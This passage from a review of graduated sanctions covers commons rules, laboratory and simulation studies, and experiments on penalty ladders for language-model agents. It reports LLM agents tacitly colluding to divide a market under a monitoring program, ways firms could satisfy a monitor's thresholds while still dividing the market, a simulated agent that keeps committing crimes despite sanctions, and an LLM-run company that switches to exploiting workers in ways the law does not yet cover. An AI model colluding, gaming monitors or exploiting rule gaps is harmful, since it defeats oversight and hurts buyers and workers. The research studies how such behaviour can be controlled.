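| Share of graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Share of differentiated sanctions | 1% | 27% | 0% |

De Moor and colleagues concluded that graduated sanctions did not play an important role. In the Netherlands and Spain, less than half of the rule-making involved a formal penalty. They suggested that users who made their own rules had less need of penalties than English commoners, whose rules came from the court of a landed estate.

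How rare graduated sanctions were depends on the definition. De Moor and colleagues first define them as sanctions that increase with the number or severity of offences, but in their conclusions they consider only repeat offences. Ostrom's definition also includes the context of an offence. A higher fine for an offence at night would fit her definition, but De Moor and colleagues code it as differentiated. By her definition, graduated sanctions were fairly common in Spain.

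Some of the Dutch rules look much like a modern penalty schedule:

- In Exel in 1621, keeping too many sheep cost 6 stuivers per extra sheep for a first offence and double for a second. For a third, the amount was still to be decided.
- In Coevorden in 1617, putting unbranded animals on the common cost 1 daalder. The owner owed another if the animals were still unbranded eight days later, and after that lost the animals.
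- In Raalterwoold in 1806, collecting manure cost 2 gulden the first time, 6 the second, and 12 the third and every later time.

The Exel fine rises with both harm and repetition. An owner with ten sheep too many would have paid 60 stuivers the first time and 120 the second, while an owner with one extra sheep would have paid 6 and then 12. The Raalterwoold fine rises only with repetition, up to a cap. An earlier Raalterwoold rule, from 1704, set a fine of 2 goudgulden for each offence of grazing sheep on protected marshland, and four times as much for sworn officials who failed to report an offender.

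A rare type of sanction can still matter. Coevorden used graduated sanctions more often than any other Dutch common in the sample, and 25 of its 99 dealt with unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses, or neglected fences and ditches, all of which posed an immediate threat to crops or livestock. Across the Dutch commons, the odds that a rule carried a sanction were about 2.4 times as high for peat and other resources below the surface, which do not grow back, as for renewable resources.

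It is unclear from the archives whether graduated sanctions helped commons survive. Dutch commons had both the most graduated sanctions and the longest recorded lifespans, but De Moor and colleagues did not test whether the two were linked. Law and geography also differed between the countries, and nineteenth-century land and tax policies ended most Dutch commons regardless of their penalties. The recorded lifespans partly depend on which documents survived, and the English average is even below the study's own minimum of 180 years. Every common in the sample was chosen for its long life, so there are no short-lived commons to compare them with. Some commons did last for centuries with few or no formal graduated sanctions, but informal ones, such as a neighbour's rebuke, left no trace in the records.

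### Laboratory groups that set their own penalties

An experiment can assign penalties at random, which avoids the selection problem. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues divided 288 students into 72 groups of four. Each group harvested tokens, worth 2 cents apiece, from a shared field on a screen. The tokens multiplied fastest where they were dense, so a group that waited could collect about 548 in a four-minute round, but only about 232 if everyone harvested immediately. In some rounds, a player could also pay one token to take two from another player.

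The six conditions differed in when players could talk and fine one another. In two of them, players could issue fines for three rounds before they were allowed to talk, and many did so without any common plan. Groups in both conditions then talked for three rounds, but only those in one received guidance, based on Ostrom's work, to discuss whether and why to use penalties, to hear both the punisher and the punished, and to settle disputes.

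| After three rounds of fines without talking | Groups | Agreed to use penalties | Median harvest per round, after penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion without guidance | 13 | 1 | 352 tokens |
| Discussion with guidance | 12 | 7 | 421 tokens |

Six of the 13 groups without guidance reached no agreement about penalties. Across the experiment, the groups that did best had agreed to fine violators jointly, which spread the cost and made revenge harder. But only nine groups chose this, and they may already have understood the game better. The evidence for the effect of guidance is stronger, because DeCaro and colleagues assigned it at random.

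The experiment provides little evidence about graduated penalties, because every fine took two tokens and the guidance concerned hearings and explanations. It supports the other half of Ostrom's principle, that users should control the sanctions. For software agents, the closest equivalent would be to let the agents or their operators discuss the penalty schedule and contest individual penalties.

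A more direct test comes from van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. They compared strict sanctions with graduated ones, whose severity depended on the offender's history, and sanctions that participants had chosen with sanctions imposed on them. The graduated sanctions rose with repeated offences, so the comparison does not test whether penalties should also rise with harm.

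### Why formal models disagree

In *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, Iwasa and Lee (2013) found that fines that grow with the offence can maximise users' total payoff when the users differ from one another. These differences matter because a single fine that stops one agent's harmful overuse may also block another agent's urgent job, as with the flat fine of 90 credits on the data service. In this model, imposing a fine uses no resources and strategies do not spread between users.

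*Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) added both features. In its model, groups must reach a minimum number of contributors or risk losing everything. Individuals can defect, contribute, or contribute and also pay a tax to fund an institution that fines defectors. They tend to copy strategies that earn more. The fine can be strict, meaning fixed, or graduated, meaning that it rises with the number of defectors in the group. For example, if a group of four needs three contributors, a lone defector pays half of the maximum graduated fine.

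This is one of the few comparisons that hold average severity constant, since the strict and graduated fines have the same mean across the possible numbers of defectors. Graduated fines increased cooperation but did little to increase the number of people who paid for enforcement. When the tax also fell as defectors became rarer, many more people were willing to pay it. When the risk of collective loss was low, graduated fines and taxes together more than tripled the share of successful groups compared with strict fines and taxes. Much of the benefit therefore came from lowering the tax when there were few defectors. The fine also doesn't depend on how much harm an individual did or whether it had offended before, so the result doesn't directly support either kind of scaling in the schedule S(h, n).

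The clearest reversal appears in Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*. Their simulated individuals play a public goods game in groups of four and can contribute any share x of their endowment between 0 and 1. A punisher with severity f and threshold u imposes a loss of

βf · exp(−(x/u)^a)

on each other player, and pays the same amount without the factor β. The exponent a determines how strict the punishment is. With a at 1,000, anyone below the threshold receives almost the full penalty and anyone above it almost none. With a at 2, the penalty falls gradually as the contribution rises. For a threshold of 0.5, contributions of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 bring 100%, 78%, 37% and 11% of the full penalty.

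These two curves are similarly severe overall. If contributions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the strict rule would impose 50% of the full penalty on average and the graduated rule 44%. The simulations don't keep severity equal, however, because f and u evolve along with the contributions.

Shimao and Nakamaru ran one version of the game in which the 2,500 individuals sit on a grid and play only with their neighbours, and another in which they meet randomly chosen opponents each time. *公共財ゲームにおける罰の厳格性と空間構造からの影響* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2010) uses an earlier version of the model and reports the average contribution after a million generations, starting from no cooperation and no punishment.

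| Partners | Graduated (a = 2) | Strict (a = 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed neighbours | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Random opponents | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Whether strict or graduated punishment sustains more cooperation depends on whether individuals keep meeting the same partners. With fixed neighbours, a punisher can raise its threshold slightly and its neighbours adapt by contributing a little more. Thresholds and contributions then rise together, and a strict penalty makes everyone meet each new threshold. The 2013 simulations also mixed fixed neighbours with random opponents. As the share of random opponents grew, cooperation fell under strict punishment and rose under graduated punishment.

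With random opponents, a player can't adapt to any one punisher's threshold, and a strict punisher may take the full loss from punishing someone it never meets again. Graduated punishment rewards partial improvement. Suppose a player raises its contribution from 0.2 to 0.3 and meets a punisher with a threshold of 0.5, full severity and β at 10. The player loses 10 points either way under the strict rule, but its loss falls from 8.5 to 7.0 points under the graduated rule. With a multiplier of 3, the larger contribution itself lowers its payoff by only 0.025 points.

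Mild punishment can win among individuals with fixed neighbours. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies*, also placed individuals on a grid, but varied how often cooperators punish instead of how the fine is graded. When contributions brought a low return, cooperators that punished rarely could not survive against defectors on their own. When the return was high enough for cooperation to survive without punishment, mild punishers won. Very large fines could hurt the punishers more than the defectors, because the cost of punishing rose with the fine.

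Shimao and Nakamaru suggest that strict punishment suits small, stable societies and graduated punishment suits fluid ones. This fits poorly with Ostrom's villages, where families were neighbours for generations and still began with mild penalties. Nobody in the model breaks a rule in an emergency or resents a penalty, so it leaves out Ostrom's reasons for mildness. The model also gives punishers an unusual advantage. Individuals with low scores are more likely to die, and on the model's grid a neighbour's offspring takes the empty place, so a punisher can gain simply by harming a neighbour.

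Under the model, a strict threshold suits software agents that punish one another within a fixed set of partners, while a graduated penalty suits those in an open market where partners keep changing. The data service doesn't fit either case well, because it imposes the fines itself and its agents gain nothing from seeing one another punished.

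## Ladders of warnings, fines and suspensions for language-model agents

A sanction ladder is a fixed sequence of penalties with rules for moving up and down it. The rising fines for collecting manure in Raalterwoold were a simple example. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a ladder in software and tested whether it would stop language-model agents from colluding in a simulated market.

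### Collusion without an agreement

The market follows a model by the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms sell two products, A and B. A language model runs each firm, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. One firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. Each can produce up to 100 units per round. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices and profits, and they keep notes for later rounds. With Q for the total output of a product, its price is

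P = 100 − Q/2

If each firm maximizes its profit given the other's output, it produces about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 per round. This outcome, the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, is the experiment's benchmark for competition.

Suppose each firm makes only its cheaper product. Its best output is 60 units, the price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800, while buyers pay more and get less. The firms can reach this point without an explicit agreement, because each can learn from past rounds that it earns more by leaving the other's product alone.

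Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rate each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion). The rating depends on how far each firm specialises in one product and how far one firm dominates each product, both compared with the equilibrium. A run in which the firms divide the market completely is rated tier 4.

### One violation, step by step

Suppose one firm has made almost nothing but product A for several rounds while its rival has made almost nothing but product B. After each round, a monitoring program called the Oracle, which uses fixed thresholds and no language model, checks the public quantities and market shares for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, outputs that stay unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. The last two apply here, so the Oracle opens a case that records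 the broken rule and the evidence.

A second program, the Controller, imposes the penalty. It can make only the moves that a public rule file permits, so a firm in good standing can receive only a warning, however strong the evidence. Before each move, the Controller checks the firm's current status and any waiting period, and afterwards it adds the move to a permanent log.

| Step | Consequence | Way back |
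| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Public notice, no cost | Expires after a set time |
| Fine | 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Clean rounds or earned credits |
| Suspension | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Expires after that time |

The fine rises with repeated violations and with the firm's profit, but not with the harm to buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use essentially Becker's condition for deterrence. In a fully divided market, each firm earns $1,800, which is $356 more than under competition. A fine of 35% of profit is $630, so it deters a firm only if the firm expects to pay it in more than 56% of rounds. That threshold falls to 26% for a 75% fine and to 20% for a 100% fine.

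A firm fined at the top rate keeps nothing from the round, whatever it produces. Its only financial reason to diversify is then to return to a lower rate, so the rules for lowering fines matter as much as the rules for raising them. A firm earns one credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and can hold up to three. Unused credits fade over ten rounds, and using one lowers the fine by one level. A firm that recovers this way goes through a short rehabilitation period before it returns to good standing.

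Relief also requires a score of at most 0.65 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. The index is 0.5 when two firms share a product equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. At the competitive equilibrium it is 0.54. The limit allows a firm to hold 77% of a product, and if each firm held that share of a different product, the run would count as tier 3, or strong collusion. On this measure alone, a firm could regain good standing well before the market became competitive.

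### Results

The experiment compared three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, every prompt contained a fixed prohibition of collusion, market division and output restriction, and a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but violations carried no penalty. The third used the ladder. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each played against a copy of themselves and against each of the other two. Each of these six pairings ran 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

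| | No rules | Written prohibition | Ladder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Tier 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Tier 2 (moderate) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Tier 3 (strong) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Combined profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The ladder lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. Under the prohibition, the mean tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

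The ladder produced 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over its 90 runs. It also granted 30 credits, of which firms used 24. The first sanction took effect around round 5 on average, and nine runs had none. The Controller refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for enough consecutive rounds. The results are therefore mainly evidence about warnings and fines. Some firms stayed under penalty for a long time. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 by round 25, including $1,442 for a single round, and its count of clean rounds was zero.

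A lower tier means a less divided market, but not necessarily lower prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that agents in an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That split counts as severe collusion, but the price is $57.50, below the competitive $63.33. If each firm instead made 30 units of each product, the price would be $70 and each firm would earn $1,500, more than under competition, but the run would fall in tier 0. The Oracle might still detect this, since it checks for outputs that stay too similar. No run ended in tier 0, so the firms do not seem to have settled on this way around the rules.

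### What the comparison leaves open

Besides imposing penalties, the ladder gave firms feedback and advice that the written prohibition did not. Every round, each firm under the ladder received a notice with its own status and its rival's. A fined firm also saw its penalty rate and how many clean rounds it still needed. Firms under sanction were advised to diversify across products, and doing so directly lowers the collusion tier. Firms under the prohibition saw the same fixed text every round.

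Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the penalties made compliance the more profitable choice. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the agents followed specific and repeated instructions better than general ones. The experiment didn't include a regime with notices but no fines, which would help to separate the two explanations. It also lacked a flat fine that took as much money on average, which would be needed to test the effect of escalation. While choosing the ladder's settings, the team varied the prominence of the fines, the timing and number of credits and how long fine levels lasted, but the paper does not report those results. The experiment therefore shows that monitoring, notices, penalties and ways to regain good standing together reduced market division far more than a prohibition did, but not whether escalation contributed to the reduction.

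### How many steps a ladder needs

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, discuss how many steps a ladder should have. The smallest possible system has two statuses, active and suspended, and needs only about three settings, such as the threshold for a violation and the length of the suspension. They argue that cautious firms may give up legitimate competition under this system, because a minor pricing anomaly can bring the same suspension as systematic manipulation. They also argue that bold firms may break the rules anyway and accept an occasional suspension.

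Changing the length of the suspension can't solve both problems. Suppose the data service suspends every flagged agent for five rounds, and an agent earns 2 credits in each active round if it complies and 17 if it exceeds its quota. Counting suspended rounds, the agent averages 1.8 credits per round by always complying and 7.6 by always violating. Complying earns more only if a suspension lasts at least 94 rounds, but at a false-flag rate of 0.02, a compliant agent would then spend 65% of its time suspended. A warning before the first suspension would reduce this problem, as it does with fines.

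Each added step also gives designers more settings to calibrate, and agents and auditors more to understand. Pierucci and colleagues estimate that a ladder with three statuses needs about nine settings and one with four needs at least eighteen. An extra step is worthwhile only if it separates kinds of behaviour that a simpler ladder would treat alike.

The right number of steps also depends on the setting. A market may need several steps to distinguish price experiments from a cartel. Content moderation may need an immediate block, since a gradual response could allow irreversible harm. For a shared resource, sanctions may have to depend on the total amount an agent has taken instead of the number of violations.

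The Cournot experiment did not compare ladders of different lengths, so these remain arguments about design. Suspension most needs justifying in that experiment's ladder, because the Controller rarely used it. But even an unused step can deter agents if they expect it to follow, and the published notices to firms under review or penalty all mentioned suspension.

### Agents that do not remember a penalty

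The firms in the Cournot market had notes and regular notices to remind them of past penalties. Johnson's ladder for a shared knowledge base must also work for agents that start each interaction with no memory of the last. The steps are a warning, a limit on how fast the agent can contribute, suspension of its privileges and finally a ban. Coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system count much more towards the next step than poor content does, so the sanction depends on both how serious the violations are and how often the agent repeats them.

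Against an agent with no memory and no attentive operator, the ladder works only by containment, which prevents further violations by agents that already have a record. Suppose an agent ignores all penalties and exceeds its data quota in each of 100 rounds, costing the others 5 credits each time. However large the fines, the harm adds up to 500 credits. If the service instead refuses all the agent's requests above the quota after its third flag, the harm stops at about 60 credits, since three flags take 12 violations on average.

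An agent that forgets a warning learns nothing from it. The warning then only gives the service time to collect more evidence before restricting an agent that may be innocent. When violations are grave and easy to prove, this extra time has little benefit, so the ladder should start with a restriction.

Software can also break a rule because it is faulty. Johnson's protocol treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and a consistent bias as a sign of intent. A faulty agent goes into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Quarantine doesn't add to the agent's violation count, but if the operator doesn't repair the agent in time, the ordinary ladder of sanctions applies. The time limit matters because a hostile agent could imitate random errors to get the milder treatment.

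Johnson simulated 100 agents for 500 rounds, with 30 runs in each of two scenarios, but no agent accumulated enough violations to reach the first step of the sanctions ladder. The reputation system may have reduced harmful agents' influence before they got that far, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. Removing the ladder changed none of the results. The paper nevertheless reports that 3.3% and 6.8% of honest or faulty agents received serious sanctions in the two scenarios. These figures can't describe real sanctions, because the simulation imposed none.

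### Narrowing an agent's authority

In the Cournot market, suspending one firm would give the other a monopoly on both products. A narrower restriction could cap the offender's output of the product it dominates and leave it free to compete in the other.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal system that sanctions agents by restricting what they may do. Each agent would have an entry in a public registry linking it to a legally responsible person or company. Machine-readable contracts would define what the agent may do, and software would check each act they govern before it happened, then allow it, block it or refer it for a decision. After a verified breach, the agent's counterparties would narrow its standing in proportion to the breach and restore it once the breach was remedied. For example, a payments agent that slightly exceeded its limit might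 need approval for large payments, while one that paid an unauthorised recipient might lose the power to pay anyone new.

The proposal also allows a principal to revoke an agent's authority completely. Revocation would cancel the credentials of any helper agents that got their authority from that agent, so it could not keep acting through them. If stopping the agent entirely would cause serious losses, the system would narrow its authority instead.

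Blycha and colleagues favour controls of this kind because they doubt that punishment affects an AI agent. A person who breaks the law suffers the consequence, remembers it and adjusts. When an agent breaks the law, the person or company behind it is liable, and the agent makes its next decision without having experienced the consequence. They consider it an open empirical question whether agents adjust to consequences at all. Their design does not depend on the answer, because an agent with less authority can do less harm even if it has learned nothing.

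The system has not yet been tested. Its software would compare each agent's behaviour with its expected pattern and could narrow the agent's authority before it broke any rule. An agent with an unusual but legitimate job might therefore lose access just when it needed that access.

### When the reason for a violation matters

Like the Japanese villagers who cut poles early, a software agent may have a reason for breaking a rule. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software institutions should take such reasons into account, and distinguishes four kinds of deliberate violation.

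| Kind | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds to save time | Penalty and a check of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | Recorded, but penalty waived or reduced |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned health images to get the ban changed | Penalty and a review of the rule |
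| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | Penalty, with no part in reviewing the rule |

Civil disobedience and trolling are both public, and in both cases the offender accepts the penalty, which may be the same for each. However, the institution treats only civil disobedience as a reason to reconsider the rule. A violation counts as civil disobedience only if the offender openly declares it a protest, gives an explanation that fits the evidence and is willing to accept the penalty. A troll gives no reason and shows signs of wanting the penalty, for instance by boasting. Violations that fit no other category count as direct disobedience.

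This distinction could correct a weakness of ladders that only count violations. Under such a ladder, if a client of the data service keeps exceeding its quota and openly argues that the quota is too small, the service will eventually suspend it. Under the scheme, the client would still pay its fines, but the service would also review the quota.

Language models can easily produce plausible reasons. An agent gains little from a false protest, since the penalty still applies, but a false claim of emergency could cancel the penalty. Waivers should therefore depend on evidence that the agent can't write itself, such as a hospital's record of the passenger's arrival. Slavkovik and colleagues require the institution to check each justification against the evidence. But they assume that the institution makes no mistakes, leave appeals to future work and did not test the scheme in an experiment.

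Car owners who are trolls are a problem for any ladder of fines, because a larger fine gives them more to show off. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that such cases should prompt a review of the penalties. A device that limits a car's speed would restrain the car whatever its owner wanted.

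## How language-model agents punish and respond to punishment

In the Cournot market, a fixed program set every penalty the language models received, and the models did not punish one another. Many experiments instead let agents punish one another, as people do in the public goods game. The agents' decisions about whom to punish and how severely then make up the penalty schedule.

### Agents as punishers

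*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) describes an early test of how severe a penalty language models choose. In short scenarios, someone has broken an agreement or harmed another person without justification, such as a knight who breaks a rule of the ruler he has sworn to obey. The model chooses a punishment that is too lenient, proportionate, or harsh compared with the harm. Chan and his co-authors reasoned that a lenient punishment may not deter, while a harsh one hurts the offender more than compliance requires. Paid workers and a GPT-3 model wrote the scenarios. Of the 786 in the final dataset, 388 concerned punishment and the rest covered sharing money and the prisoner's dilemma. Across the whole dataset, larger GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions tended to choose options that could pass for cooperative,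 while other models showed little change with size.

This test checks whether a model's punishments scale with the harm done, but not whether they scale with the offender's record. The model also gives up nothing to punish, and the offender can't react. A model that picks the proportionate option in this test may punish quite differently when it has to give something up to do so.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies the donor game, in which agents decide how much of their resources to give to one another. Twelve copies of one model play twelve rounds. The more successful half survive to the next generation, where new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. In one version, an agent could punish another by spending x units to take away 2x, so spending 10 units destroyed 30 in total. *In Search of Machine Normativity*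 (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) summarises the results over ten generations. Agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than without the option. Agents running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources. Outcomes also varied between runs of the same model, and both models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence that models can differ widely than of how current models behave.

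Agents can also punish the wrong targets. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), groups of four agents running Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, played ten rounds of the public goods game with the same endowment and multiplier as in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. In one condition, agents could then assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others, again paying 1 token to take 3 from the target. The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

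| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Among Teo's language-model agents, it slightly lowered them at every model size. At three sizes, higher contributors received clearly more punishment, the reverse of a proportional sanction. Only the largest model punished mainly low contributors, and its contributions did not rise either.

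People sometimes punish high contributors in revenge for an earlier penalty, but these agents were not taking revenge. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next. At two model sizes, agents already targeted high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo cautions that the targeting changed with model size and prompt wording. The software also counted any answer it could not read as zero punishment.

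Punishment may also have failed to help because of the study's design. The contribution prompts in its appendix list past contributions and earnings but do not mention punishment, so an agent deciding how much to contribute could notice a penalty only as an unexplained loss of earnings.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents decide what counts as a violation. The agents share a fishery and vote on a norm written in ordinary language. Each then reads a summary of what a few others have done and decides whether to punish anyone. In a version with rule-following agents, cooperation collapsed faster after the researchers switched punishment off. With language models, the researchers removed voting and learning from peers but not punishment, so how much punishment contributes to cooperation among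 those agents is unknown.

An agent's instructions can also lead it to punish those who enforce a norm. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which agents could punish cheats and those who let cheats go unpunished. In two of the ten runs where the prompt described the agents as very bold and vengeful, almost all of them cheated and punished the few who tried to punish cheating.

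### Agents that avoid punishing

Other models barely punish. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven agents choose every round between a group that allows punishments and rewards and one that allows neither. The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment with the same basic design, and the share of people who chose the sanctioning group is for the final rounds only.

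| Players | Choices of the sanctioning group | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 93% | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
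| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All five versions contributed less than the four conventional models, and three chose the sanctioning group less than half the time. In one explanation of its choice, o1-mini wrote that a group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so o1-mini would earn the most by contributing nothing. But o3-mini at medium effort joined the sanctioning group every time, so reasoning does not always lead a model to avoid sanctions. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs.

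Every model used rewards more often than punishments, while people did the opposite. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged because it moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's. GPT-4o agents kept contributing about two thirds of their tokens while hardly ever punishing anyone. The possibility of punishment may have kept them contributing, or they may have contributed anyway. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because agents chose their own group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence.

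### Sanctions in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested more directly how agents respond to penalties. Their ten townspeople all ran on the same Grok model from xAI, each with its own written profile. The researchers have an interest in the outcome because two of them designed the protocol behind the town's signed records, and all three designed the rules that can refuse an action. To limit bias, they registered their hypotheses and methods before each study and published the code and every run.

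Agents who committed crimes gained Influence, a score that determined their wages. Punching or intimidating someone brought 80 points. The researchers compared two ways of proving a reported crime. With witnesses, a report succeeded with a probability taken from Australian police figures, such as 0.486 for intimidation. With signed records, every report of a real crime succeeded. The penalties were the same in both cases, so the comparison varied the certainty of punishment but not its severity.

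In the first comparison, agents could report a crime only at the police station. Few went there, and they reported 16% of crimes under witness proof and 4% under signed records. When the researchers let agents report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes under either system. Under witness proof, 21 of 50 reports (42%) succeeded, compared with 36 of 39 (92%) under signed records. The three unsuccessful reports under signed records did not match any crime.

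The table lists one agent, Anchor, separately from the other nine. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. Each row is the total of five runs, which lasted three game days in the first comparison and two in the second.

| Where agents could report | Enforcement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
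| Police station | None | 152 | 39 |
| Police station | Witnesses | 249 | 18 |
| Police station | Signed records | 251 | 9 |
| Anywhere | Witnesses | 126 | 28 |
| Anywhere | Signed records | 107 | 11 |

When agents could report from anywhere, there were 154 crimes under witness proof and 118 under signed records. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the sanctioned agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after all but eight sanctions, seven of which came in the last two hours of a run. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict it had been told to create.

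The other nine agents committed fewer crimes under enforcement, and fewer still when proof was certain. They can't have learned much from their own penalties, since they received only three in the second comparison. The prompt is a more likely cause. It said that a reported crime "is always proven" under signed records but only "may be proven" under witness proof. Because certain proof always came with this announcement, the study can't separate their effects. The difference could also be partly chance, since runs with identical rules varied a great deal, and in one of the five matched pairs the town with signed records had more crime.

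### Whether crime still paid

Even an agent that weighed costs against gains might have continued offending, because the expected penalty was too low. A proven report of intimidation, the most common crime, cost the offender 210 points. With a reporting rate of 0.33, Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimated the expected penalty as

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 with signed records

0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34 with witnesses

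Both are below the gain of 80 points. To satisfy Becker's condition, the penalty would have had to exceed 242 points with signed records and about 499 with witnesses. Alternatively, with certain proof and a penalty of 210, a reporting rate above 38% would have been enough. Becker's model therefore predicts the continued crime, which does not in itself show that the agents ignored penalties.

Another result suggests that the calculation didn't matter much to the agents. The researchers ran six more towns in which Influence had no effect. If agents had been offending to gain Influence, crime should have fallen. Compared with their matched towns, three had less crime and three had more. Agents that do not respond to gaining Influence are unlikely to respond to losing it. However, the researchers did not test a penalty of 500 points or one that rose with each conviction, so the study doesn't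 show whether such penalties could have stopped Anchor.

Agents that reported crimes also risked being attacked by the offenders. In the first comparison, offenders committed 28 crimes against agents that had reported them under witness proof and 33 under signed records, 25 of them in one run. The figures in the second comparison were 15 and 17. Some of these attacks would probably have happened anyway, since Anchor offended constantly and had only nine possible victims. But an agent that wants to avoid attacks has a reason to stay silent. Silence is a bigger problem under an escalating schedule than under a flat one, because an unreported violation goes unfined and also keeps later fines lower.

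### Threats in a single decision

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger response to the threat of punishment. Language models played 10,000 simulated people, each with an age, income, education and other traits drawn from national statistics. Each person chose once between two legal options and an illegal one, such as stealing from a luxury shop. When punishment wasn't mentioned, Qwen2.5-72B chose theft in 1.2% of cases for one developed country, close to that country's recorded rate of 1.35 thefts per 100 people.

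The researchers then added a description of the likely punishment, on a scale from 0 to 5. Crime rose sharply at level 0 ("rarely get in trouble for it") and fell as the descriptions became harsher. At level 3 ("serious consequences likely") and above, no simulated person chose the crime in any of the three scenarios.

This is evidence about announced threats, since none of these agents received a penalty. It also can't separate the effect of severity from that of certainty, because the descriptions changed both. Crime had already reached zero at level 3, so the two harsher levels could not reduce it further. A complete absence of crime is also unlike human behaviour, since some people commit crimes that carry long prison sentences.

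The result is compatible with Anchor's behaviour if both models were following their prompts. A model playing an ordinary person can draw on many texts in which fear of prison deters people from crime. Anchor's prompt described a character who counted a confrontation as a success.

Wang and colleagues also simulated a company with three workers over four months, using DeepSeek-Chat to play the company, whose goal was to maximise profit. When new laws raised the fines for one way of exploiting the workers, the company recalculated its risks and kept looking for ways to profit at their expense, switching to one that the law did not yet cover. Similarly, in one of the simulated towns that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents turned to punching after they had used up their intimidations. A penalty for one violation can therefore lead agents to commit a worse one, which is the problem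 that marginal deterrence addresses.

### Preventing violations instead of punishing them

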